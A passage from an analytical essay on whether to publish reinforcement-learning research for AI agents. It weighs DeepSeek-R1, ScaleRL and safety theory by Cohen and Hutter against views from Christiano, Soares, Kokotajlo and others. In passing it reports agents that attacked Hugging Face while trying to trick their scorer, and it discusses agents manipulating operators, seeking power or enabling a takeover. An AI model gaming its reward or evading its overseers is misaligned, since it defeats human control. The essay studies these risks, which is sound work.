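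With this method, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME during training. It reached 86.7% when it answered repeatedly and gave its most common answer. The finished R1, which went through further stages to make it more readable and useful, scored 79.8%. DeepSeek had roughly matched o1's result on this exam. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because o1's is measured against a different finished model and R1-Zero's against its own starting point.

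| | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | RL, with no details | GRPO, with its formula |
| Reward | Not described | Rules for accuracy and format |
| Settings | Not described | Listed in the expanded paper |
| Training data | Not described | Described by type; samples released |
| Trained weights | Withheld | Released |

The choice of settings can greatly affect results. In one of DeepSeek's comparisons, PPO did much worse than GRPO with one parameter at 0.95, the default in most public code, but nearly as well with it at 1.0. A team that tried PPO with the default could have concluded that the whole approach was weak. DeepSeek also published the learning rate, the number of questions per step and the point at which it doubled the permitted length of an answer, a change that brought a jump in performance. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the path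 from GRPO to R1, notes that the original report also records two unsuccessful attempts from early in the project. That record helps rivals too, because they can avoid repeating the failures.

Publishing the R1-Zero recipe also spread a training setting that bears on the danger of the resulting agents. DeepSeek used a KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point, but replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore kept R1-Zero close to its own recent behaviour, and the reference could drift far from the original text predictor over 10,400 steps.

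### How the method spread

Copies of DeepSeek-R1 appeared quickly. In April 2025, *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) listed several projects. Hugging Face's Open-R1 set out to reproduce every training stage in public, SimpleRL-Reason in Hong Kong tried the method on small models, and TinyZero at Berkeley looked for a low-cost version. A model with about 7 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, reached 43.3% on the AIME, the best result among the open copies of R1-Zero at the time. By May, there were enough replications for *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) to survey how the groups had built their datasets and rewards.

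*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* in September, describes the training details and data more fully. Others had started copying the work months earlier, so the main idea, a workable reward and the released weights had been enough for them to begin.

OpenAI already had o1, so *p* was close to zero for OpenAI. Most of the visible copies in this wave were small models from universities and open-source groups far from the frontier. A publication can therefore change what thousands of people are able to do while barely changing when the leading developer builds something dangerous. But larger developers also used the published work, as later research on scaling RL shows.

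### How much is public about scaling RL?

In October 2025 a team working largely at Meta published a recipe called ScaleRL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out which choices matter as RL training grows. (A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip.) They fitted each method's results to an S-shaped curve:

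$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\times\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the share of test problems the model solves at the start, and *R*<sub>C</sub> is the share it solves after training with computing power *C*. *A* is the upper limit that this share approaches as *C* grows. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the computing power needed for half the gain from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* controls how steeply the share rises. With three times *C*<sub>mid</sub>, for example, a method with *B* = 1 has achieved 75% of that gain and a method with *B* = 2 has achieved 90%.

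The curve lets a developer judge a method from a small training run. For one model, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training and closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. The team also showed that a method that performs better with little compute may have a lower performance limit and do worse with more compute. A developer with the published curve can abandon such a method early.

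Almost everything in ScaleRL had already been published. Its starting point resembles GRPO, with a modification from another published method, DAPO. Its training objective comes from a report by the Chinese company MiniMax, as does a fix for small numerical mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model. The fix, which uses more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. ScaleRL also drops the KL penalty, as in other reports of large-scale training. This is direct evidence that researchers at a very large developer used what others had published, including an easily overlooked detail.

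The distinction between a better ceiling and better efficiency helps in estimating *T*. If a result only saves computing power, a developer who lacks it can compensate by spending more. If RL budgets grew tenfold each year, to take an invented example, a method that halves the computing power needed would be worth about 3.6 months of budget growth (log 2 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.30 of a year). If they grew a hundredfold each year, it would be worth 1.8 months. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar amount between two generations of xAI's Grok, so an efficiency trick could quickly lose its value for a leading developer.

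Extra training does not replace a method with a higher performance ceiling in the same way, but a developer who lacks the better method might reach the same performance with a better model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, highlights the finding that a larger model overtook ScaleRL's smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

The academic share of this work is growing. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studies how to divide the computing power spent on generating attempts during RL, and it partly used a cluster at Carnegie Mellon University. But Khatri and colleagues say that reliance on large experiments sidelines most of the academic community, and before their study they found mostly isolated papers on new algorithms and reports on particular models. The public knows a working recipe and how to test improvements to it. That lowers *p* for the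 next paper on the basic method more than for results on things the recipe doesn't cover, such as agents that keep learning over very long tasks.

### How long does a lead last?

The lag between the best closed models and the best models with openly released weights gives a rough idea of how long others take to catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

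The lag of open models behind closed ones varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag has also changed over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the coding benchmark WeirdML. R1 followed o1-preview by only four months, though it did not fully catch up.

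These figures are not estimates of *T*. A lag in released models includes the time needed to raise money, buy chips and run the training, so rivals may have found the method well before their model came out. Distillation shortens the lag without anyone rediscovering the method. Closed developers may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, which would make their real lead longer than the lag between releases. The lag was also measured while many groups were publishing, and it would probably be longer if they all stopped.

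Another mismatch is that the lag measures how soon followers catch up with leaders, while *T* in the formula is the time leaders would take to find something an outsider has discovered. The leaders have more staff and computing power, so their *T* may well be shorter than four months when they are actively looking. It could be much longer if they have no reason to look for what the outsider found.

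### Newcomers and leaders

A published improvement helps different people in different ways. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) distinguishes an access effect, where more people can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where everyone who already had data gets better performance from it.

Their model starts with a function *f* that turns an amount of data *d* into performance. More data always helps, but eventually by less and less. One kind of improvement makes each piece of data more useful, so performance becomes *f*(*ad*), with *a* greater than 1. Suppose a new method doubles the value of data, a newcomer has 1 million examples, and a leader has 100 million. The newcomer now performs as if it had 2 million examples and the leader as if it had 200 million. If some task becomes possible at 150 million,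 the improvement lets the leader do something new, while the newcomer can do only what others already could.

Tucker and colleagues think cheaper training only partly evens out competition between developers. Large firms often get more value from the same improvement because they have more customers and products to apply it to. In a market where only the best system counts, an improvement that everyone can use doesn't change who is ahead. Their analysis concerns data and leaves out the cost of computing, so it applies to RL only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because an RL agent uses computing power to generate much of its own training data.

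If a leading developer is going to build the first dangerous agent, the performance effect of publication brings that agent forward. The access effect increases the number of groups that could build the next one. R1 seems to have had a large access effect and a smaller performance effect, but the formula captures only the performance effect. A critic of publication could reasonably count wider access as an additional harm, particularly if they hope to control these agents by supervising a handful of companies.

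### From earlier access to earlier danger

*w* is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, and differing estimates of it cause much of the disagreement among safety researchers. Conjecture criticises an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about RL from human feedback, which rewards a language model according to people's ratings. Christiano held that the technique mattered little to AI companies' results at the time, and that as it came to matter more, it was increasingly certain that somebody would develop it anyway. He expected safety research in general to contribute only a small part of total progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed things up.

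Conjecture replies that an idea can remain little known for years even when it seems obvious in hindsight. It says that people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning, a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then began training their models to do it. On this account, *T* was measured in years, even though the technique can be explained in one sentence. But this was before ChatGPT, when, as Conjecture itself says, there was much less commercial pressure to find such techniques. The race to reproduce o1 suggests that *T* has since become shorter for methods with an obvious payoff.

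Conjecture also argues that a small early advance has large effects later, because progress is exponential for a while. Under exponential growth, the advance adds more and more to capability, but on its own it brings every later threshold forward by the same amount of time. If capability doubles every six months and a paper raises it by 5%, every later threshold arrives about 13 days sooner, however early the paper comes out. The time saved grows only if the advance also speeds up progress, for instance by attracting investment or giving researchers better tools. In that case, *w* could exceed 1.

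There is also reason to think *w* is often close to zero. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL training at 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75% of the compute used in its initial training on text. A developer who found the method a year late could have applied it to a newer model within weeks and made up most of the delay. In that case, the delay matters only if dangerous agents would otherwise have arrived during that year.

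Follow-up research is harder for a late developer to recover. GRPO led to modifications by several companies, then to studies comparing them, and each step took calendar time. This suggests a higher *w* for results that open a line of work than for results that complete one. It also suggests that authors will tend to underestimate *w*, because they decide whether to publish before the follow-up work exists. Christiano also worries that if people withhold a technique while computing power keeps growing, its eventual discovery may produce a sudden jump in capabilities. Conjecture answers that finding hidden capabilities early itself speeds up AI.

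### Does theory drive capability?

The history of R1 gives some support to the view that publishing theory rarely speeds up the builders of powerful agents. DeepSeek designed GRPO to save resources, chose its rewards because models could exploit the alternatives, and tested its main hypothesis by training a model. None of these steps depended on AIXI or on results about exploration in general environments.

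ScaleRL used theory mostly to break ties. Khatri and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the advantage in GRPO, found that they performed about equally, and chose the one that was "theoretically sound and marginally better". The numerical fix, which came from a company's training report, made far more difference. On this evidence, 0.02 is not an unreasonably low *w* for a theorem about general RL.

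The counterclaim is that people versed in AIXI helped shape the companies that scaled up AI. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter and then co-founded DeepMind. Veness, who built the working approximation of AIXI, co-wrote the DQN paper. Leike joined DeepMind after his thesis and later moved to OpenAI, where he worked on training language models with human feedback.

This is evidence that the theory and the companies attracted some of the same people. It is weaker evidence that the theorems helped them build anything, because people who want to create general AI are likely both to read about AIXI and to join a laboratory. If the theory had an influence, it was probably by persuading talented people that general agents were a well-defined goal worth pursuing. That effect can be large, but it comes from the field's founding ideas, which have been public for more than twenty years,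 and one more proof about AIXI's choice of weights would add little to it.

The exception would be a theory that let developers predict which training methods will work. Khatri and colleagues describe RL scaling as "more art than science" and rely on fitting curves to the results of expensive experiments. A theorem that replaced even some of those experiments would be very useful to builders, and the paper presenting it would be hard to tell apart from others in the field until somebody tried to use the result.

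### When AI systems do the research

All these estimates assume that people do the rediscovering. If AI systems take over much of the work, *T* should fall, but not all the way to zero. Finding a training recipe takes both thinking and experiments, and faster thinking doesn't make a training run finish sooner. If *L* is the time spent on thinking and programming, *s* is how much faster AI makes that work, and *E* is the time spent waiting for experiments, then

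$$T=\frac{L}{s}+E$$

Suppose the twelve months in the invented recipe case consist of nine months of labour and three of experiments. If AI makes the labour three times as fast, *T* falls to six months and the acceleration from publishing halves, from 2.16 months to 1.08. *T* stays above three months however fast the labour becomes, unless the AI systems also choose their experiments better.

A rich developer can run experiments much faster. The larger comparison runs for ScaleRL used 16,000 GPU-hours each, which is 16 hours on a thousand chips if the work divides perfectly, and more than ten days on 64. Extrapolating from shorter runs reduces *E* further. The leading developers would also be the first to use their own best models for research. So withholding would probably stop affecting them first, while still slowing groups with fewer chips and weaker models.

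Automated research could also make publication matter more. A paper speeds up builders only if someone notices it, and the story of chain-of-thought prompting suggests that useful ideas can go unnoticed for years. A system that reads every new paper and tests the promising ones would find more of these ideas. Detailed accounts of how researchers reached a result, like the reconstruction in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, might teach such a system how to look for the next one. An obscure theoretical result would then be more likely to be used, but also quicker to rediscover, and it isn't clear which change would be larger. If the result also made the automated researchers more capable, each month of earlier access could bring the next advance forward too, and *w* would no longer be small.

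## What would safety research lose if the work were withheld?

Much of the work on making general RL agents safe is general RL theory, so a rule against publishing that theory would hold back safety results too. People who favour withholding worry about capability externalities, where safety research unintentionally helps make AI more capable. But research on capabilities can also help safety, because some safety results began as questions about how well a general agent can perform. Three papers from 2020, all co-written by Cohen and Hutter, show how hard it can be to separate a safety result from the agent it describes.

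### An agent that tries everything

Designers would like a guarantee that a general agent will eventually behave well in any environment. This guarantee usually takes the form of asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every computable environment, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. This seems a modest requirement, since past mistakes don't count against the agent.

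Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that it is still too much to ask. For any event you care to name, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses every recognisable chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either perishes or ends up so confined that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried. The proof goes roughly as follows:

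1. Pick any behaviour, such as driving at full speed with the camera off, and suppose the agent tries it only ten times in its whole life.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after an eleventh try.
3. An agent that never makes the eleventh try does badly in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. To qualify, it must keep trying every behaviour for as long as the opportunity recurs.
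4. If each try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks to zero.

With an ε of 1%, for example, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 tries.

The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. A slightly weaker version covers agents that become optimal only on average over time, such as the Thompson sampling agent that Leike studied. Even without the assumption, all the asymptotically optimal agents known in 2020 would eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. But the theorem gives no estimate of how long this would take.

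The result doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can always collect half a point or try an alternative that may start paying a full point at some unknown time. At first the agent gives the alternative a 50% chance of ever paying, which makes one try worthwhile. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it lowers that chance to about 1 in 103 and never tries again. Whether an agent becomes cautious soon enough depends on its initial beliefs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) notes that these beliefs may lead AIXI to avoid traps or steer into them.

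An agent can also explore without trying everything. One early reader of the 2020 paper remarked that a person can order an unfamiliar dish while being confident that it isn't poisonous. The theorem allows this kind of exploration, but the agent needs some source of confidence that an untried action is safe.

Cohen and colleagues could have stated this result without publishing an agent, because it covers every agent with a certain property. But they needed a definition of that property, which came from earlier work by Tor Lattimore and Hutter on how well general agents can perform. If that work had been withheld, people without access to it would have had no reason to prove that the property was dangerous, and those with access might have kept trying to build agents that had it.

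### Agents that defer to a mentor

The same paper introduces Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person or an existing program people trust. Mentee has beliefs about both its environment and the mentor's behavior. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

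Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. This is because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it eventually has little left to learn from the mentor. It can then predict accurately how much reward the mentor would earn, and it would change its behaviour if it were earning less. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among Mentee's hypotheses, and that rewards in the distant future count for little.

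They also tested an approximation on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also outperformed its mentor while deferring to it on only about 7% of steps. This is an easy test, since real mentors don't know where every trap is. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that Mentee will avoid traps when it acts on its own.

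Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that weakness with an agent that plans for the worst case:

$$\pi_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here π is a policy, ν is a model of the world, and *V* is the future reward the agent expects from that policy in that model. The agent forms the set *M*<sub>*t*</sub> by adding models from most to least probable until their total probability reaches β. Suppose a new corridor leads to a high-reward loading bay in one of these models and to the stairwell in another, while the familiar shelf is safe in both. In the worst case the corridor is worth nothing, so the agent stays at the shelf. It asks its mentor for help when the mentor might do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

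This agent also matches its mentor in the limit while asking for help less and less. Its main safety guarantee concerns any event *E* that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where *w*(μ) is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The constant *c<sub>E</sub>* is the relative probability of a doctored copy of that model, in which reward drops to zero forever once *E* happens. Since *E* has never happened, no evidence can count against the copy. As long as the copy stays in *M*<sub>*t*</sub>, causing *E* looks worthless in the worst case, and the agent does something else or calls the mentor.

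The proof about exploration also relies on untested copies of the world. An asymptotically optimal agent can't ignore a copy in which it could reach heaven, just as a pessimistic agent can't ignore one in which it could suffer permanent loss. Both proofs need a set of hypotheses broad enough to contain such copies, which general RL theory provides and the textbook setting usually doesn't.

The guarantee applies directly to the box and the camera. If nobody has ever put paper in front of the camera, doing so is an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do it. Designers don't have to describe the event in advance or even recognise it as dangerous.

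But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If *w*(μ) and *c<sub>E</sub>* are each one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model becomes more probable before the agent takes over. If that brought *w*(μ) close to 1, a β of about 0.99999 would be enough. The agent also needs a trustworthy mentor and rewards that in practice never fall to zero. It is too slow to run except with very simple models.

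If Cohen and Hutter had published only the idea behind their agent, "assume the worst and ask for help," safety researchers would not have had the result. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent improves on that approach because of which models it ignores and when it calls the mentor, and nobody could check its guarantee without those details. The same details create a capability externality, since a company would also like an agent that matches its human supervisor while needing less and less supervision.

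Later work used the published details. In 2022 Cohen and co-authors applied pessimism to imitating people, and the resulting imitator became the proposed fix for the KL penalty on language models. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" with "Don't do anything I might never do". This requires a trained system that can decline to choose an action and ask for help. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* returns to AIXI and describes a pessimistic variant that occasionally defers to one or more safe mentors. Cohen could have continued part of this work privately, but other people could join it because he published.

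### An agent with no ambitions outside the room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI, an agent designed to have no incentive to seek power. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It is designed to maximise reward only within the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, when it has already received all the reward for that episode.

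The agent could still learn a wrong model, such as one in which the current episode's reward depends on something that will happen outside after the door opens. That model could fit all the agent's experience and give it a reason to influence the operator. The remedy is to assign a lower initial probability to models that use more computer memory. This relies on the assumption that a model that fits the agent's experience but contains this kind of dangerous error needs more memory than the true model, roughly because it has to represent more of the outside world.

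If that assumption holds and the penalty on memory is severe enough, BoMAI eventually plans with a harmless model, with a probability as close to 1 as the designers choose. A separate theorem shows that it also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor. There is little evidence for the memory assumption. Cohen and colleagues report, only as a proof of concept, that among better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory. They have only informal arguments about how BoMAI behaves before it settles on a harmless model. BoMAI might also give the operator a convincing wrong answer, though they think people could safely find and correct such errors by trial and error.

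The room and the rule about the door are easy to describe without the algorithm. But the authors argue that until a well-defined algorithm stands in for future AI, "all design and analysis would be hand-waving". They could have withheld only the rule for when BoMAI explores, since that part is closest to capability research. Readers would then have had a safety argument for an agent that might be useless. Withholding the rule would also have protected little, because no computer can run BoMAI in a reasonable time.

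### AIXI Labs and the argument from short timelines

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that announced itself in July 2026, is the clearest current example of a group that builds on and publishes this research. It models risks and safeguards using variants of AIXI and tries to apply the findings to agents based on language models. It names Cohen's work on cautious agents as a main inspiration. One of its aims is to persuade leading scientists that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe, but it promises to publish findings against that view too.

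AIXI Labs is more willing to publish than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older safety organisation that announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default. The main reason AIXI Labs gives is that very powerful AI will probably arrive too soon for the group's theory to speed up capabilities.

The same delay would limit the theory's benefits. Suppose a theorem takes eight years to affect how companies build agents, and there is a 30% chance that dangerous agents are at least eight years away. The expected harm from faster capabilities and the expected benefit from safer designs both shrink to 30% of what they would otherwise be. Short timelines therefore make the decision less important without showing whether the harm or the benefit is larger. AIXI Labs itself says its practical safeguards are likely to succeed only if timelines are somewhat longer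 and alignment turns out to be fairly easy. Those longer timelines would also give companies more time to use its theory.

The argument works better for benefits that arrive faster than the harm. A proof that a popular safety method fails could change a scientist's or regulator's mind within a year, without anyone turning it into a product. The argument is therefore stronger for work meant to influence people's judgement about risk than for work on safer agents. If AIXI Labs becomes good at applying theory to language models, it will weaken its own claim that theory takes too long to matter.

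In the comments on the announcement, a reader asked what would happen if somebody built a working AIXI variant, and how the group would handle a discovery that made such systems more capable. The group replied that it doesn't try to build approximations of AIXI, and that it would if anything argue against training language models to be more like AIXI. The reader pointed out that real systems must decide in finite time, so applying the theory to them requires approximations. That seems right, although approximating a cautious agent's safeguards doesn't necessarily require approximating AIXI's planning.

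The group conceded that the worry has some basis, and mentioned Q Labs, a startup that wants to create AIXI. It added that engineers usually produce a capability before theorists explain it, and that only useless alignment research is free of this risk. The last claim is too strong, because the theorem about exploration is useful and what builders learn from it is mostly what to avoid.

Another commenter doubted that AIXI is the right model, because developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want and have an incentive to keep training methods in which that signal works. That could keep them using short episodes and text prediction instead of moving towards AIXI. AIXI Labs accepts that it needs a more rigorous argument for its claim that powerful RL agents converge on some version of AIXI. If the claim is false, publishing the theory would be less useful for safety, but probably also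 less useful to people building agents.

### Sharing what agents can do

Paul Christiano makes a more practical case for openness about language model agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). At the time, these agents were mostly programs that prompted a language model to break a task into steps and carry them out. He wants researchers to share test tasks, results and detailed accounts of what the agents do well and badly, along with small improvements in agent design when these are hard to separate from the results.

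Christiano thinks the worst outcomes in the next few years would come from surprise. A developer who underestimates a model may guard it poorly or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to what they believe AI can do. He guesses that a realistic improvement in understanding of what models can do could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" is that sharing this information does five to ten times as much good as harm, partly because the people pushing AI forward fastest already know their models well, so published results mostly inform everybody else.

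He is much less sure about making the agents better. If researchers neglect agents while companies spend billions on larger models, easy improvements pile up, and a later burst of investment could exploit them all at once. Christiano guesses that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents gives back half a day later, because somebody has already made the easy improvements. He also guesses that a day of safety research is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. On these figures the exchange breaks even:

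$$0.5\ \text{days} \times 2 - 1\ \text{day} = 0$$

He would accept any figure from 0 to 0.9 for the fraction of a day recovered. At 0.2, the exchange loses the equivalent of 0.6 days, and at 0.9 it gains 0.8. He tentatively guesses that better agents are good for safety on balance, but he strongly discourages anyone from improving them to reduce risk.

Christiano was optimistic partly because those agents took steps that people could read and judge, and he thought they might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. One critic replied that developers would train agents end to end with RL, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. Developers have since relied much more on RL, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to work out how to trick their scorer. This weakens the case for improving agents, but it also gives outsiders more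 reason to want to know what the agents do, which strengthens the case for sharing test results.

Christiano's argument doesn't extend easily to publishing new training methods. Governments and the public learn something from a report that an agent can break into a company's servers, but the method used to train it mostly informs people who could train another. A rule that withheld general RL research could exempt evaluations and so keep the main benefit he describes.

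### The case for publishing almost nothing

Leake objects to asking only whether a result helps alignment. Alignment researchers need to finish before somebody builds a dangerous system, so a result that helps them a little and the people building AI systems a lot leaves them worse off. Those builders are far more numerous and better funded. Leake also thinks that alignment researchers need fewer ideas from outside, and that a safe design is so easy to get slightly wrong that hardly any research helps only alignment.

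The number of builders matters less if most of them have no use for the result. If there are a hundred builders for every alignment researcher, a paper equally useful to everyone helps builders a hundred times as much in total, but a proof about pessimistic agents might save an alignment researcher a year and a typical builder no time. Researchers who answered Leake also said that good capability ideas are hard to find, and that builders ignore most ideas until somebody shows that they work. If they are right, a paper with strong experimental results deserves more caution than one with a speculative idea.

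Nate Soares of MIRI argues for caution because some research has to happen in sequence, with each step depending on ideas from the previous one, so adding people doesn't speed it up. In his example, one part of alignment takes 25 years however many people work on it, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 26 years away. Research that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, too few to finish that part, even if the same research also completes all the work that could be done in parallel. Soares therefore rejects the defence that a piece of work helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

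Soares and Christiano disagree about how productive later days of safety research will be. Christiano expects them to be more productive because many more people will work on safety once AI is visibly dangerous. Soares doubts that the world will respond so well, and argues that even if it did, the newcomers would struggle to work through a sequence of new ideas in only a few years.

Soares sees value in some theoretical research on agents because it may supply concepts that later work needs, but asks researchers not to publish large advances that are especially likely to bring powerful AI forward. If unusual research does shorten the time until powerful AI, it is more likely to shorten it by a lot, because nobody else would have found the same thing a few months later.

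Withholding can slow safety work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose a safety programme has four steps of two years each, and private circulation adds six months to each step because the right person takes longer to find the previous result. The programme then takes ten years instead of eight. The invented theorem about exploration brought dangerous agents forward by less than a day in the acceleration formula, so withholding it would be a poor trade if that delayed the programme by even a week. The invented training recipe brought them forward by about nine weeks, and few safety projects would lose that much time without it.

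### Fewer people checking

Secrecy also leaves fewer people to find mistakes. Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal was correct, but Leike's later work showed how little the result meant. A private group can do some of this checking, but its members often share the assumptions that need questioning.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries about the same loss on a much larger scale. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) predicts that a company that builds AI as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task will try to keep it secret for months. Perhaps a few dozen people would then have to work out whether it is safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks they would most likely trust a system that is misaligned. If the system is aligned, the same few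 people might control something powerful enough to help them take over the government.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race between developers worse. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China would learn of a secret project anyway. He compares such a project to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. One reader objected that American companies probably spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project, so publication could still speed up an American rival.

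He proposes that companies publish what their best internal systems can do, along with the argument that they are safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers test the systems under monitoring. The weights would stay private. He expects this to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking the systems, and he accepts that some dangerous people would learn some things sooner.

This argument applies to some methods too. Outsiders can test how a system behaves without knowing how its developers trained it, but they can't fully judge a safety argument that depends on the training. For example, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a KL penalty but kept updating the reference model. A reviewer who knew only about the penalty could easily have overestimated how much it restrained R1-Zero. The company could share such details with reviewers confidentially, without publishing a complete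 recipe.

The argument is weaker for a method that nobody has used. If a university researcher withholds a new algorithm for long-term planning, no powerful system goes uninspected, and the researcher gains little power over anyone. The danger Kokotajlo describes arises if a frontier developer independently finds the algorithm and starts using it. Outside scientists would then be studying an agent whose design they had never seen, and the researcher who understood it might not know anyone had built it.

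## How can the author of a single result decide?

A researcher with a finished paper on general RL must decide whether to publish it, usually without knowing what frontier developers already have. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what such an author should consider. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI and its critics had both borrowed their arguments from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

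### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people who want to stop them. A paper does little for attackers who could have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another anyway. Authors often also argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe tell them to leave this out of the decision and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

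Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they follow research, how much money and skill they need beyond the paper, and whether they can use a defensive idea for attack, as when a description of a detector helps someone evade it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

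Which groups benefit depends on what the author releases. An original insight helps very capable groups that had not quite reached it themselves. Code matters more to weaker groups, since strong ones can rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights matter most to groups that can't afford the training run.

For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe again consider whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They also consider how many people would look for a fix, whether an effective one exists, and how quickly it would spread. Software flaws are favorable to defenders on all these factors, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Publication helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key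 system in each building. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would help defenders even less, because it doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to patch. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this on a comparison of fields, not on measurement. They also left out the ordinary benefits of open science, so an author could accept that their conclusion applies to a paper and still have good reason to publish it.

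### When the attacker is also the defender

The framework covers deliberate misuse, whereas the main fear about general RL agents is that a well-meaning developer will lose control of one. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending the framework to accidents by considering careless or hurried users instead of attackers. The best remedy may then be to repair the technology itself, perhaps before publication. But the careless user and the person who repairs the technology may work for the same company. If a frontier developer reads a paper on planning over longer horizons, it may build the dangerous agent and then be the only one able to contain it.

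Comparing such a paper with a software flaw shows where the framework still works and where it becomes awkward.

| Factor | Flaw in common software | Method for planning over longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Would the dangerous party find it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful | Quite possibly, if a frontier developer is looking |
| Can that party use it? | Easily, if someone supplies the code | A frontier developer can; most others lack the chips |
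| Does it help whoever must prevent the harm? | Yes, it shows what to repair | Only if it also shows how the agent fails |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually, within weeks | Nobody has an efficient one for very capable agents |
| Would the fix spread? | Automatically, in many cases | To a few companies, if they accept the cost |

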